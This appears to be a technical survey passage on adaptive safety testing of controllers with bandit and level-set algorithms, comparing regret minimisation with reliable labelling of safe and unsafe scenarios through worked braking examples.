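Suppose ε = 0, C on ice has averaged −0.2 over 20 runs, B on the wet road has averaged 0.5 over three runs, and B on ice gave 1 in its only run. The values are 0.89, 0.87 and 1, so APT tests B on the wet road next. The rule doesn't require the noise level, H or the budget as inputs, and the tester can stop at any time. Each pair may also have its own threshold.

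For K pairs, the probability that APT fails is at most

exp(−T/(64R²H) + 2 ln((ln T + 1)K)),

where the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance R². For the nine braking pairs, this bound drops below 5% after about 6,800 tests.

Locatelli and colleagues also prove a lower bound. They take one problem in which every pair is above the threshold and K others in which one pair has moved to the same distance below it. With a noise variance of 1, every algorithm fails on at least one of these problems with probability at least

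exp(−3T/H − 4 ln(12(ln T + 1)K)),

even if it knows all the distances. The two bounds match in the sense that both fall exponentially with T/H. Their rates, 1/64 and 3, still differ by a factor of 192. The result therefore settles how difficulty depends on the distances, but it doesn't tell an engineer how many tests to schedule.

Locatelli and colleagues add that the same strategy minimizes cumulative regret if the learner knows the highest mean in advance, but safety testers rarely know it.

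### Fewer wrong labels instead of none

Under the exam's all-or-nothing standard, one pair that is almost impossible to label can also take up most of the tests. Suppose 99 pairs lie 0.5 metres from the threshold and one lies 1 centimetre from it. The hard pair then contributes 10,000 of H's 10,396. A tester that knew the distances and equalized nΔ² would spend 962 of 1,000 tests on the hard pair. If it instead tested every pair ten times, it would mislabel about 0.55 pairs on average, with nearly all of that error coming from the hard pair.

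Aggregate regret, the expected number of wrong labels, rewards the second plan. To minimize it, Tao and colleagues start from a tester that knows the distances and minimizes the sum of the error bounds, Σ exp(−2nᵢΔᵢ²), within the budget. At the optimum,

nᵢΔᵢ² + ln(1/Δᵢ)

has the same value for every pair that gets any tests. The logarithm is large for pairs close to the threshold, so they get fewer tests than under APT's plan, and the closest may get none.

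Their algorithm LSA (Logarithmic-Sample Algorithm) has to estimate Δᵢ from the average reading. A pair's average can land almost exactly on the threshold by chance, which would make ln(1/Δᵢ) enormous and stop LSA from ever testing the pair again. LSA therefore uses √n as a rough stand-in for 1/Δ and tests the pair with the smallest value of

α × n × (average reading)² + ½ ln n,

where α is a fixed parameter. Suppose α = 1, one pair has averaged 0.05 over 100 runs, and another 0.5 over four runs. LSA's values are 2.55 and 1.69, so it tests the second pair. APT with ε = 0 has values of 0.5 and 1, so it goes back to the first pair for a 101st run.

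A larger ε would also keep APT away from hard pairs. But if the budget is ample, a large ε makes APT test pairs within ε of the threshold too rarely. The best ε depends on T and on the pairs' unknown distances from the threshold, and APT did poorly in Tao and colleagues' experiments when ε was badly chosen. LSA performed well on very different problems with a single setting of α.

LSA is optimal up to constant factors for every set of distances, whereas equal testing may need on the order of K times the best budget. However, the constants in the LSA proof are large. With α = 1/20, the theorem requires at least 801 tests per pair. It then guarantees that T tests do about as well as the lower bound allows with T/128,160 tests.

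### Finding one option that passes every threshold

The goal of good-arm identification is to find one option above a threshold or conclude that none exists. *Multi-Objective Good Arm Identification with Bandit Feedback* (Jiang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2025) extends this to M thresholds. Each test returns M readings, and an option is good only if all M means reach their thresholds.

In safety testing, this definition fits a search for compound failures, such as a car that stops too late and also leaves its lane. It doesn't fit a search where breaking either requirement counts as a violation, since crossing one threshold would be enough. The definition also fits the opposite task of finding one controller that meets every requirement.

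The algorithm, MultiTUCB, estimates each option's shortfall g, the largest amount by which any of its means misses its threshold. A good option has a shortfall of zero or less. After n tests of an option with noise variance σ², its score is

estimated g − √(2σ² ln(KMn)/n),

and MultiTUCB tests the option with the lowest score. It stops and names an option when the upper confidence limit on that option's g is at most a tolerance ε. If every option's lower limit is above zero, it reports that no good option exists. Either answer is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

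The number of tests depends heavily on whether a good option exists. With ε = 0 and a small δ, the main term of the bound is 4σ² ln(1/δ)/g² for the best option alone if a good one exists, and the sum of such terms over all options if none does. For example, with nine unrelated pairs, a noise variance of 0.25 and a single threshold at a severity of zero, the main term is 6.25 ln(1/δ) if one pair has a severity of 0.4, or 19 tests for δ = 0.05. If all nine have a severity of −0.4, it is nine times as large, or 169 tests. M enters the main term only through its logarithm, so adding requirements adds few tests. With one threshold and ε = 0, the bound matches the one Kano and colleagues proved in 2019.

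### Related pairs: level set estimation

When pairs resemble one another, one test can help label many of them. Level set estimation is the task of finding every point where an unknown function exceeds a threshold. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos and colleagues, 2013) presents an algorithm, LSE, for problems such as mapping where the algae in a lake exceed a harmful level. LSE uses a Gaussian process and the same campaign-wide confidence intervals as GP-UCB.

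LSE keeps the intersection of all the intervals it has computed for a pair, so the range of possible severities never widens. In safety terms, it labels a pair unsafe once the bottom of that range is above −ε and safe once the top is at most ε. These labels are final. LSE spends each test on the unlabelled pair with the greatest ambiguity, which is the smaller of two distances, from the threshold up to the top of the range and from the threshold down to the bottom. If the range is simply the current interval, then

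ambiguity = β^(1/2)σ − |μ|.

Ambiguity is high when a pair is uncertain and its mean is near the threshold. Three pairs with β = 4 and a small ε show how this differs from other rules.

| Pair | Mean | Standard deviation | Interval | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 to 3.0 | already labelled unsafe |
| Q | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.9 to 0.7 | 0.7 |
| R | −1.5 | 0.8 | −3.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 |

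GP-UCB tests P because P has the highest upper limit. LSE tests Q. A tester that always picks the most uncertain pair tests R, which is almost certainly safe. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes this last rule as ignoring how close a point is to the threshold.

With β^(1/2) fixed at 1.96, the ambiguity formula is the straddle rule, which Bryan and colleagues proposed in 2005 without a theoretical guarantee. Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024) still describe straddle as a heuristic, although researchers have developed extensions with guarantees.

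LSE stops when it has labelled every pair. Gotovos and colleagues prove that this takes at most T tests, where T is the smallest number that satisfies

T/(β_Tγ_T) ≥ C₁/(4ε²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every wrong label then belongs to a pair within ε of the threshold. The bound on the number of tests follows from the sum of squares in the GP-UCB proof. The ambiguity of a tested pair is at most half the width of its interval, and the squares of these half-widths add up to at most C₁β_Tγ_T/4. Since ambiguity never rises from one test to the next, the ambiguity at test T is at most √(C₁β_Tγ_T/(4T)). Once this limit is at most ε, LSE can label every remaining pair.

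### The same bound for always testing the most uncertain pair

A tester that always picks the pair with the largest σ gets the same guarantee, and the proof is even shorter. Let s_t be the σ of the pair chosen for test t, just before the test. No test ever raises any pair's σ, so after T tests the largest remaining σ is no more than any of s₁ to s_T. Therefore

T × (max σ_T)² ≤ Σ s_t² ≤ C₁γ_T/4.

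Multiplying by 4β_T, dividing by T and taking the square root gives

2β_T^(1/2) max σ_T ≤ √(C₁β_Tγ_T/T).

The left side is the width of the widest interval, apart from a negligible difference between β_T and β_(T+1). The right side is b, the bound on GP-UCB's average severity regret.

The same value of b gives different guarantees for GP-UCB and uncertainty sampling. For nine unrelated pairs, b is 0.95 metres after 10,000 tests. With GP-UCB, at least one test is then guaranteed to have come within 0.95 metres of the worst severity. With uncertainty sampling, every pair whose severity is more than 0.95 metres from zero is guaranteed to have an interval entirely on one side of zero. In the braking example, this settles the sign of six of the nine pairs. If the tester labels pairs by the sign of the posterior mean, a severity only has to be half as far from zero for its label to be guaranteed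 correct, as in the LSE theorem, and eight of the nine labels meet this condition.

The bounds are little help in seeing how the rules differ in practice, so the next table shows each rule step by step on the nine braking pairs, with the usual prior, a noise variance of 0.25 and δ = 0.05. For simplicity, every reading equals the true severity, and LSE's ε is close to zero.

| Rule | Tests | Tests of A on ice | Pairs with a settled sign | Severity regret per test |
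|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-UCB | 1,000 | 990 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Most uncertain pair | 1,000 | 111 | 8 | 3.5 |
| LSE | about 310 | 1 | 9 | 3.2 |

GP-UCB runs B on ice only twice. Its interval for that pair is still −1.2 to 3.0, so it has not confirmed a one-metre violation. Uncertainty sampling settles every pair except C on ice, which would take about 2,400 tests in total. LSE settles all nine pairs much sooner because it stops testing a pair once its label is clear and uses about 215 tests on C on ice. Both sorting rules have a high severity regret per test, and this doesn't fall with more testing if the tester keeps cycling through every pair.

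According to the LSE theorem, a tolerance just under 0.2 metres, enough to fix all nine labels, takes about 83,000 tests instead of 310. The proof replaces ambiguity with the half-width of the interval, which drops the |μ| term, so the bound applies equally to a tester that never uses its readings. The bound therefore doesn't reflect the main practical advantage of LSE, which is that it stops testing pairs far from the threshold.

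### Later level set methods

Several later methods choose tests to reduce a different quantity. *Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) presents one algorithm for finding either a maximum or a level set. At each step, the algorithm reduces the total uncertainty among the points that still matter, which for a level set are the unlabelled ones. It allows for tests with different costs and noise levels, so it could suit a team that has both a fast, crude simulator and a slow, accurate one. The paper also uses the algorithm's general guarantee to recover and strengthen earlier results for level sets.

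Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) choose the test expected to add most to the region identified as above the threshold, with an extra term for variance. This is closer to the aim of a tester that wants to document as many violations as possible. Their guarantee on exploration holds even if the prior is wrong, but it is asymptotic, so it doesn't establish how much the tester will know after a given number of tests.

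*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* connects the problem to adaptive experimental design, which plans measurements to reduce the uncertainty that matters for a particular question. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee*, by Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, handles continuous factors such as speed without replacing them with a finite grid.

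Ishibashi and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε, δ)-Accurate Level Set Estimation with a Stopping Criterion*, argue that existing methods often explore too much because they lack an effective stopping rule. Their method stops when further tests are unlikely to improve the result.

If severity jumps where the car's brakes lock, a Gaussian process that assumes continuity may label both sides of the jump with too much confidence. For this reason, *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* compares Gaussian process methods with methods that learn a classifier directly.

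### What choosing the context is worth

A tester who can choose the context can study icy roads even in a dry month. In *Active Context Selection Improves Simple Regret in Contextual Bandits*, Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026) measure how much this choice helps in a related task. After T tests, a learner recommends one of n controllers for each context. Its regret is how much worse the recommended controller performs than the best one in that context, averaged over contexts and weighted by how often each occurs.

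If context j gets a share q_j of the tests, the best possible worst-case shortfall there is of order √(n/(Tq_j)). With p_j as the frequency of context j, the weighted total is

√(n/T) × Σ p_j/√q_j.

When contexts arrive on their own, q_j equals p_j. When the learner can choose, the best share is proportional to p_j^(2/3), which gives rare contexts more tests than they would otherwise get. The resulting rates are

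passive: √(n/T) × Σ √p_j

active: √(n/T) × (Σ p_j^(2/3))^(3/2).

Suppose 90% of roads are dry, 9% wet and 1% icy. Out of 1,000 tests, the active learner runs 39 on ice, compared with about 10 for the passive learner. Yet the active learner's rate is only 5% lower, so the passive learner could match that rate with about 11% more tests. If all contexts are equally common, the two rates are identical.

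The gain can reach the order of k^(1/4) for k contexts when one context dominates and the others are equally rare. For example, if one of 10,000 contexts has a frequency of 99% and the rest share the remaining 1% equally, the active rate is 3.9 times lower, so the passive learner would need about 15 times as many tests to match it. The theorems assume that the number of tests is far larger than 1/p_j even for the rarest context, which here means far more than a million tests.

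Weighting regret by frequency is questionable in safety work, because the fatal failures may occur in a rare context. If dry, wet and icy roads matter equally but occur 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, the same formula gives a passive rate 2.8 times the active one, so the passive tester needs nearly eight times as many tests. A team that cares about every context therefore has more reason to control which contexts it tests than the published comparison suggests.

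Shahverdikondori and colleagues also prove that the learner can fix each context's share of tests in advance without worsening the order of its worst-case rate. In their worst case, every context is hard. Adapting to results can still save tests when some pairs are easy, as in the braking example, where the learner labels clear cases quickly.

When contexts share information, the gain depends on their features. Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li (2026), in *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, assume that the expected result is a linear function of d known features of the controller and context. They measure uncertainty as the variance of the most uncertain controller in each context, averaged over contexts. If contexts are drawn at random and regularization is negligible, the expected value of this measure is at least d/T, however the learner picks the controllers.

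A learner that also picks the contexts can bring the measure down to C/T, where C depends on the problem and lies between a constant and d. The regret bound is proportional to the square root of the measure, so it can improve by a factor of up to √d. With 25 features, the bound can be up to five times smaller, or the same bound can be reached with up to 25 times fewer tests. In the worst case, C equals d and the rate is the same as for passive learning. In experiments on warfarin doses and joke recommendations, the algorithm needed fewer samples than the alternatives.

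Both papers guarantee a good recommendation in each context rather than a correct label for every pair. The uncertainty measure that Brunskill and colleagues use is still relevant to sorting because it covers every controller, not just the best one. When this measure is small, most contexts have narrow intervals for all controllers.

### Estimating the volume of violations

When the test factors are continuous, a tester can't count the wrong labels but can estimate how much of the test space violates the requirement. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) does this by dividing the space into boxes and fitting a separate Gaussian process in each. Separate models can fit a severity function that is smooth in one region and changes abruptly in another.

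Part-X spreads some tests over a box, then adds others where its model predicts the smallest safety margins. If the confidence limits put the whole box on one side of the threshold, Part-X labels it safe or violating. Otherwise it cuts the box into equal parts along a randomly chosen direction, until the parts reach a minimum size. Part-X keeps running some tests in labelled boxes, mostly where the model predicts more violations, and withdraws a label if new results contradict it.

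The estimate of the violating volume is the total volume of the boxes labelled violating, divided by the volume of the whole space. Suppose Part-X ends with 64 equal boxes, of which 55 are safe, three violating and six undecided. The estimate is 3/64, or 4.7%. Even if all the labels are right, the true share could be as high as 14%, because the undecided boxes could all be violating. Since the estimate is a share of the test space, it equals the chance of a violation in real driving only if all conditions are equally likely.

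The theorems bound the volume of wrongly labelled space. For one box that contains n tests, they use the error rate

[ln(1/P) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1]/n,

where P is a probability that comes from the box's model and α is the allowed chance that the bound fails. With P = 0.1 and α = 0.05, this is 16% for 100 tests and 2% for 1,000. The proof subtracts each box's rate from 1 and multiplies the results. Ten boxes with 100 tests each therefore get a guarantee that holds with a probability of only 19%, compared with 82% for 1,000 tests each.

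These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. The analysis treats the kernel's parameters as known and the boxes as independent, but in practice the tester estimates the parameters from data. The formula for a single box comes from a theorem about random samples, whereas Part-X chooses its samples to find small safety margins. The main theorems also assume that the mislabelled volume is already within a stated tolerance, so they need a separate argument that this is likely. The volume estimate is useful evidence, but it is not an unconditional bound on what testing missed.

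Pedrielli and colleagues tried Part-X on standard test functions and a simulated F-16 aircraft. Part-X can also evaluate another tester's results without choosing any tests itself. The journal version of *Part-X* recommends this kind of evaluation for deciding whether a test suite is large enough, since a team can keep adding tests until the estimated chance of undiscovered violations is acceptable.

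### A guarantee for actively chosen tests without a Gaussian process prior

Methods based on random samples usually lose their guarantee when earlier results determine the next test. In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) address this problem for a drone that tries to overtake another on the way to a gate. They want to label each starting state by whether the drone's policy will get it to the gate safely.

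The method draws a pool of random untested states and scores each by how likely the current model is to mislabel it. It tests the state with the highest score, refits the model and repeats until every remaining score is low. The fewer states it needs to test, the stronger the bound on the share of new random states that the final model mislabels. The bound relies on the scores not missing real errors, so the method adjusts them using a separate set of randomly chosen, tested states. The adjustment uses conformal prediction, which sets error margins from past errors without assuming a particular probability model.

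In two-dimensional experiments, the new method's bound on mislabelled states was about 2%, with a 5% allowance for failure of the conformal step. In the four-dimensional experiment, the bound was 1.2%, but the allowance was 15%, so the smaller bound isn't clearly a stronger guarantee. An iterative method based on random samples had a bound of 5%. Variants of another random-sampling method had bounds as low as 0.3% but needed many more samples. The bounds for these two methods cover only unsafe states labelled safe, while the new method's bound also covers safe states labelled unsafe. The comparison leaves out runs of the new method that failed to finish within 70 iterations.

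The choice of scores made little difference to the guarantee. On one two-dimensional slice, testing near the estimated boundary and testing at random both gave a bound of 1.9%. Boundary testing tended to produce final models with fewer false positives and false negatives, but the bound didn't reflect this difference.

The proof also seems to rely on a stronger guarantee than conformal prediction usually gives. The usual 95% guarantee is an average over calibration sets and new states, but the proof uses it as if the adjusted scores caught every mislabelled state for 95% of calibration sets. With only the usual guarantee, missed states could add as much as 5 percentage points on average, raising a bound of 1.9% to about 6.9%.

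Even a true bound of 1.9% may be too weak when violations are rare. The finished parking agent that Xu, Wang and colleagues tested failed in 1.4% of the logged configurations. A model that labelled all of those configurations safe would be wrong about 1.4% of them, so it would meet the bound without identifying any violations.

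## Theorems on the conflict between low regret and reliable identification

On the nine braking pairs, GP-UCB ran 990 of its 1,000 tests on one pair and settled only one label. LSE settled all nine labels in about 310 tests, but its severity regret was high. Better algorithms can't remove this conflict completely. Several theorems show that a tester with low cumulative regret must give a less reliable final answer, and some quantify the loss of reliability.

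Most of these theorems come from bandit research, where the aim is to find the "best arm", the option with the highest average reward. If each violation earns a reward of 1, the best arm is the pair with the highest violation rate, which a tester would call the worst pair.

### What low cumulative regret does to the final answer

Low cumulative regret improves the final answer up to a point. If a tester picks one of its T past tests at random and reports it, its expected simple regret equals its average cumulative regret, R_T/T. A cumulative regret of order ln T therefore gives a simple regret of order (ln T)/T. A tester that ignores cumulative regret can do far better, because its simple regret can fall exponentially with T.

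Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz prove that a tester can't have both. Suppose it guarantees an expected cumulative regret of at most Cε(T) for every set of violation rates, where ε is a function of T and C may depend on the rates. Take any three or more distinct rates below 1, with a gap of Δ between the two highest. For some way of assigning these rates to the pairs,

expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) e^(−Dε(T)),

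where D doesn't depend on T. The theorem covers only some assignments because a tester that always reports pair 7 is right whenever pair 7 happens to be the worst. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a shorter form, in which simple regret is at least e^(−CR_T). If cumulative regret grows as ln T, simple regret can fall only as a power of T. An exponential fall requires cumulative regret that grows in proportion to T.

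The proof uses an unlucky campaign in which the pair with the highest rate, μ₁, and the pair with the lowest, μ_K, both pass every test they get. The tester then cannot tell them apart. If it favours the right one, swapping their rates makes it wrong, so averaged over all assignments of rates to pairs, it is wrong at least half the time.

The rest of the proof bounds the probability of such a campaign. A pair with rate μ passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − μ)ⁿ, and low regret keeps n small. As long as the worst pair keeps passing, the results look exactly like those from a system in which that pair is perfectly safe. In that system the highest rate is μ₂, and every test of the safe pair loses μ₂. The regret guarantee therefore allows at most Cε(T)/μ₂ such tests on average. The same reasoning limits the tests of the pair with the lowest rate to Cε(T)/(μ₂ − μ_K). The unlucky campaign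 then has a probability of at least

[(1 − μ₁)^(C/μ₂) × (1 − μ_K)^(C/(μ₂ − μ_K))]^ε(T),

and each wrong report costs at least Δ.

The three pairs that fail in 50%, 30% and 10% of runs illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose A on ice, the 50% pair, passes all its early tests. A tester with asymptotically optimal regret then gives it about ln T/kl(0, 0.3) tests, or 26 in a campaign of T = 10,000. The chance that A on ice passes all 26 is about 1 in 67 million, and in that case the tester reports B on ice instead. With uniform sampling, which runs every pair equally often, the chance of reporting the wrong pair is below 10⁻⁵⁷. Both chances are too small for an engineer to notice the difference in practice.

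### When uniform sampling wins

For K pairs, uniform sampling followed by reporting the pair with the highest observed rate has an expected simple regret of at most

Σᵢ Δᵢ exp(−Δᵢ²⌊T/K⌋),

where Δᵢ is the gap between the rate of pair i and the highest rate. This falls exponentially, so uniform sampling beats UCB once T is large enough. For moderate T, Bubeck and colleagues recommend UCB, especially when there are many pairs. With 1,000 pairs and 10,000 tests, uniform sampling runs each pair only 10 times, while UCB soon concentrates on the pairs that fail most often. For small T, they conclude that little can be said.

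Their simulations used 20 options and 10,000 repetitions. In one experiment, uniform sampling performed well for about the first 80 tests, and after that UCB did better. The researchers never saw uniform sampling regain the lead, because simple regret fell below computer precision first. They therefore advise applying their lower bound only to very long campaigns.

Wider margins make UCB more like uniform sampling. With a margin of √(α ln t/n) after n tests of a pair, the bound on simple regret falls as T^(−2(α−1)). Raising α from 2 to 3 changes this rate from T⁻² to T⁻⁴ and increases the main term of the bound on cumulative regret by about half.

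Uniform sampling isn't the best method for finding the worst pair either. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe Successive Rejects, which works in K − 1 phases and drops the least promising pair after each. Its simple regret is of order exp(−cT/(H ln K)), where c is a constant and H is the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over the other pairs.

Bubeck and colleagues show that both kinds of regret can tend to zero, so the conflict concerns how fast they can fall. In their schedule, the tester repeats the current recommendation once after the first exploratory test, twice after the second, and so on, so that only 140 of the first 10,000 tests are exploratory.

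### A pair just above the threshold

Simple regret concerns only the worst pair. The conflict is much more serious when the tester also needs verdicts on the others.

Suppose one pair fails in 50% of runs and another in 12%, and the requirement allows a violation rate of at most 10%. Both pairs are violations. In a campaign of 10,000 tests, a tester with asymptotically optimal regret runs the 12% pair about

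ln T/kl(0.12, 0.5) = 9.21/0.326 = 28 times.

To distinguish 12% from 10%, the tester needs a 95% interval that extends no more than 2 percentage points on each side. That takes about 1.96² × 0.12 × 0.88/0.02², or roughly 1,000 tests. Stopping early when the results look clear doesn't avoid the need for this many tests. Each test supplies an average of kl(0.12, 0.1) = 0.0021 units of evidence, and the tester needs at least 2.12 units to be right 95% of the time, which again takes about 1,000 tests.

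The next table shows what different numbers of tests achieve. Regret is the expected number of violations the tester gives up by not running the 50% pair. The last column assumes the tester calls a pair unsafe if at least 10% of its runs failed.

| Tests of the 12% pair | Regret | Standard error of its rate (percentage points) | Chance of the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (optimal regret) | 11 | 6.1 | 67% |
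| 80 (UCB with a margin of √(3 ln t/(2n))) | 30 | 3.6 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 1.0 | 98% |
| 5,000 (uniform sampling) | 1,900 | 0.5 | over 99.9% |

After 28 tests, the tester has typically seen three or four failures. With three, the 95% interval runs from 2% to 28%, so the only defensible verdict is "undecided". If the tester has to choose a label, it labels this pair correctly two times in three, but the same rule would also label a pair with a true rate of 8% unsafe in 39% of campaigns. A formal verdict needs a minimum of 1,000 tests, and that is only a minimum because the observed rate will fall below 12% about half the time. The tester needs roughly 2,000 tests for an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes 10%.

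A longer campaign doesn't solve the problem, because the number of times the regret minimiser tests the 12% pair grows only as ln T. It would need more than 10¹⁴⁰ tests in total to test that pair 1,000 times. A tester could instead spend 1,000 of the original 10,000 tests on the pair, which would reduce the expected number of observed violations from 5,000 to 4,620.

The regret minimiser allocates tests by how close a pair's rate is to the highest rate, but the number needed for a verdict depends on how close it is to the threshold. If a 45% pair replaced the 12% pair, the same asymptotic formula would give it about 1,800 tests, although about five on average could be enough to show that its rate is above 10%. Uniform sampling avoids the worst of this mismatch when there are few pairs. With more than ten pairs and 10,000 tests, it too gives each pair fewer than 1,000, and a thresholding rule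 such as APT is a better choice.

### One parameter between two goals

*Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification* (Degenne, Nedelec and colleagues, 2018) starts from website experiments, where a company wants to choose the better of two versions without losing too many sales during the test. At each step, its algorithm, UCB_α, picks the option whose average result plus α times its margin is highest. It stops when one option's average minus its margin exceeds the other's average plus its margin.

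With α = 1, this is ordinary UCB, which is not guaranteed to stop. UCB keeps the upper limits of the two options roughly equal, so their intervals keep overlapping. With α above 1, the upper limits of the wider intervals stay roughly equal, but the narrower intervals eventually separate. As α grows without limit, the choice comes to depend only on which option has had fewer tests, and the algorithm approaches uniform sampling.

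Suppose the noise has variance σ², the gap between the two options is Δ, and the algorithm may be wrong with probability about δ. For small Δ and δ, the main terms of the bounds are as follows.

| α | Regret when testing stops | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8σ² ln(1/δ)/Δ | no guarantee |
| 1.5 | 12.5σ² ln(1/δ)/Δ | 325σ² ln(1/δ)/Δ² |
| no limit | 32σ² ln(1/δ)/Δ | 64σ² ln(1/δ)/Δ² |

Switching from α = 1.5 to uniform sampling multiplies the regret bound by 2.6 and divides the testing time bound by five. Degenne and colleagues also extend the bounds to more than two options.

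Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, combine the two goals in a single cost. An experimenter tries several treatments on a large population, then stops and gives one treatment to everyone who remains. The cost is

c × (length of the experiment) + (regret over the whole population),

where c sets the price of one more round of experimentation. When c is close to zero, the theory reproduces the Lai–Robbins formula for regret. When c is very large, it reproduces the known optimum for identifying the best arm with a stated confidence.

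Their main example of a good algorithm is top-two Thompson sampling. It draws a "leader" that is probably the best treatment and a "challenger" that might be better, and picks the leader with probability β. In a simulation with six treatments and a population of 100 million, lowering β from near 1 made the experiment much shorter with a negligible effect on total regret.

They also find that the cost of experimenting affects only how often an efficient policy uses the best treatment. Whatever the costs, the policy divides the remaining tests so that the evidence against each of the other treatments grows at the same rate. The theory assumes a very large population and a single best treatment, and it doesn't suit cases where the differences between treatments are almost undetectable.

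This model fits a company that has to choose one controller for a whole fleet. A worse controller does harm during the trial and would do more after it, so regret measures harm in both phases. The model doesn't fit a search for violations, because nobody deploys the pair that fails most often.

### The Pareto frontier for the worst pair

A Pareto frontier is the set of results where one goal can improve only at the expense of another. In *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021) study the frontier between cumulative regret and the probability of naming the wrong arm as best after a fixed number of tests, T. They note that a tester with asymptotically optimal regret can't reduce this error probability below order 1/T.

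Their main theorem covers problems with K pairs, results between 0 and 1, and a gap of at least Δ between the two highest rates. If a tester's error probability is at most e^(−φ)/4 on all these problems, its regret on some of them is at least

φ(K − 1)/(8Δ).

For nine pairs and Δ = 0.1, an error probability of 1% requires a regret of at least 32 violations on some problem. Each further tenfold reduction in error probability adds at least 23. These are lower bounds, but they suggest that the worst pair can be found reliably with fairly low regret, compared with the regret of 380 for the verdict on the 12% pair alone.

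As with simple regret, an error probability that falls exponentially with T requires cumulative regret that grows in proportion to T.

Zhong and colleagues also present an algorithm, BoBW-lil'UCB, that can come close to either end of the frontier. It runs for exactly T tests, always picks the pair with the highest upper limit, and reports the pair with the highest average. Its margin after n tests of a pair is proportional to

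√(ln(ln(β + (1 + ε)n)/γ)/n),

where β and ε are fixed and γ is the tuning parameter. A large γ narrows the intervals and favours pairs that have failed often, while a small γ sends more tests to neglected pairs. Setting γ = (ln T)/T gives nearly optimal regret. A much smaller γ, which depends on the gaps between the pairs, makes the error probability fall exponentially.

One of the paper's examples has 256 options, one with a rate of 0.5 and the rest with 0.45. After a million tests, both guarantees hold for γ between 1.85 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.38 × 10⁻⁵. But the example uses ε = 0.01, which makes the theorem's bound on the error probability about 1.7 even at the lower end of this range, so the bound guarantees nothing. With ten million tests and γ = 10⁻⁹, the bound drops to 0.009.

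The experiments compared BoBW-lil'UCB with UCB_α, using 10,000 runs for each setting. In simulations with 64 options, one option had a rate of 0.5 and the others were lower by 0.05 or 0.1. Another experiment used 22 films with at least 50,000 ratings each, and a third used 109 compounds tested against a protein of interest in cancer research. BoBW-lil'UCB returned the wrong option in less than 1% of runs. UCB_α, set to the same 1% error limit, took longer and had higher regret, and its regret varied more between runs in the simulations.

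The comparison isn't entirely fair, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. UCB_α stops once it has enough evidence, whereas BoBW-lil'UCB stops at a T chosen in advance. A tester that doesn't know the gaps between pairs can't tell which T will keep errors below 1%.

### From the worst pair to all pairs

All the results so far concern one best arm, and most assume it is unique. If two pairs shared the highest rate, no amount of testing could identify a single worst pair, although it would be useful for a safety engineer to know about either.

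Qin and Russo explain why these methods don't extend to judging every option. Bandit algorithms save effort by learning just enough about an inferior option to rule it out as the best. Estimating every option accurately requires many more tests of the clearly inferior ones. A safety tester often needs those tests, because a pair can be far from the worst and still break the requirement.

Other work covers all options. *Trading off rewards and errors in multi-armed bandits* (2026), a recent posting of a 2017 study by Erraqabi and colleagues, combines reward with accurate estimates of every option's mean. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) minimizes the sum of average regret and typical estimation error. It also describes Simchi-Levi and Wang's frontier between cumulative regret and the largest error in the estimated gap between any two options.

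The two-pair example shows why such a frontier exists. After n tests of the 12% pair, the regret is 0.38n and the standard error of its estimated rate is √(0.1056/n). Therefore

standard error × √regret = 0.20,

whatever n is. Halving the error quadruples the regret.

According to *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023), earlier designs mostly deal with this conflict by making bandit algorithms sample inferior options more often. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) studies learners that choose several options at once and shows that the trade-off depends on how much feedback they get. In testing, the corresponding question is whether testers see each fault separately or only a combined score when a run has several faults.

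These papers measure errors in estimated rates or gaps, which is stricter than sorting pairs by a threshold, because sorting doesn't require a precise rate for a pair that is clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Determining whether a pair with rate p is above or below a threshold τ takes about 2.12/kl(p, τ) tests at 95% confidence, and each test adds p* − p to regret, where p* is the highest rate. With p* = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, a pair with a 45% rate adds about 0.3 to regret before its label is settled, and a pair with a 12% rate adds about 380. Almost all of the conflict between low regret and correct labels therefore comes from pairs close to the threshold and far from the highest rate.

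### Regret and worst-case safety in adaptive control

A preprint from August 2026 makes a related argument about controllers that learn while they run. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, studies the system

x_(t+1) = a x_t + u_t + w_t,

where x is the distance from the target, u is the control input (not severity here) and w is a disturbance of at most 1 in size. The constant a lies between −Δ and Δ but is otherwise unknown. Ho proves that the lowest peak distance any controller can guarantee is exactly 1 + Δ. He also argues, in a separate proposition, that regret is "blind to the worst-case peak in both directions".

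A controller with low regret can still have a dangerous peak, because regret is a sum over all steps. Over 10,000 steps, a single excursion of 100 adds only 0.01 to the controller's average distance from the target. Conversely, a controller that always stays one unit further from the target than the benchmark accumulates a regret of 10,000 without ever having a large peak.

Ho's proposition is about a controller's operating cost, where a large excursion is the harm to avoid. A tester is looking for large excursions, so the proposition doesn't apply directly to a tester's regret, and only part of the argument carries over.

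When severities are fixed and the tester can choose any context, low severity regret means the tester has come close to the worst case, because at least one test must be within the average regret of the worst severity. The opposite direction does carry over, in that high severity regret doesn't mean a tester missed anything. LSE had high severity regret on the braking pairs and still settled every label.

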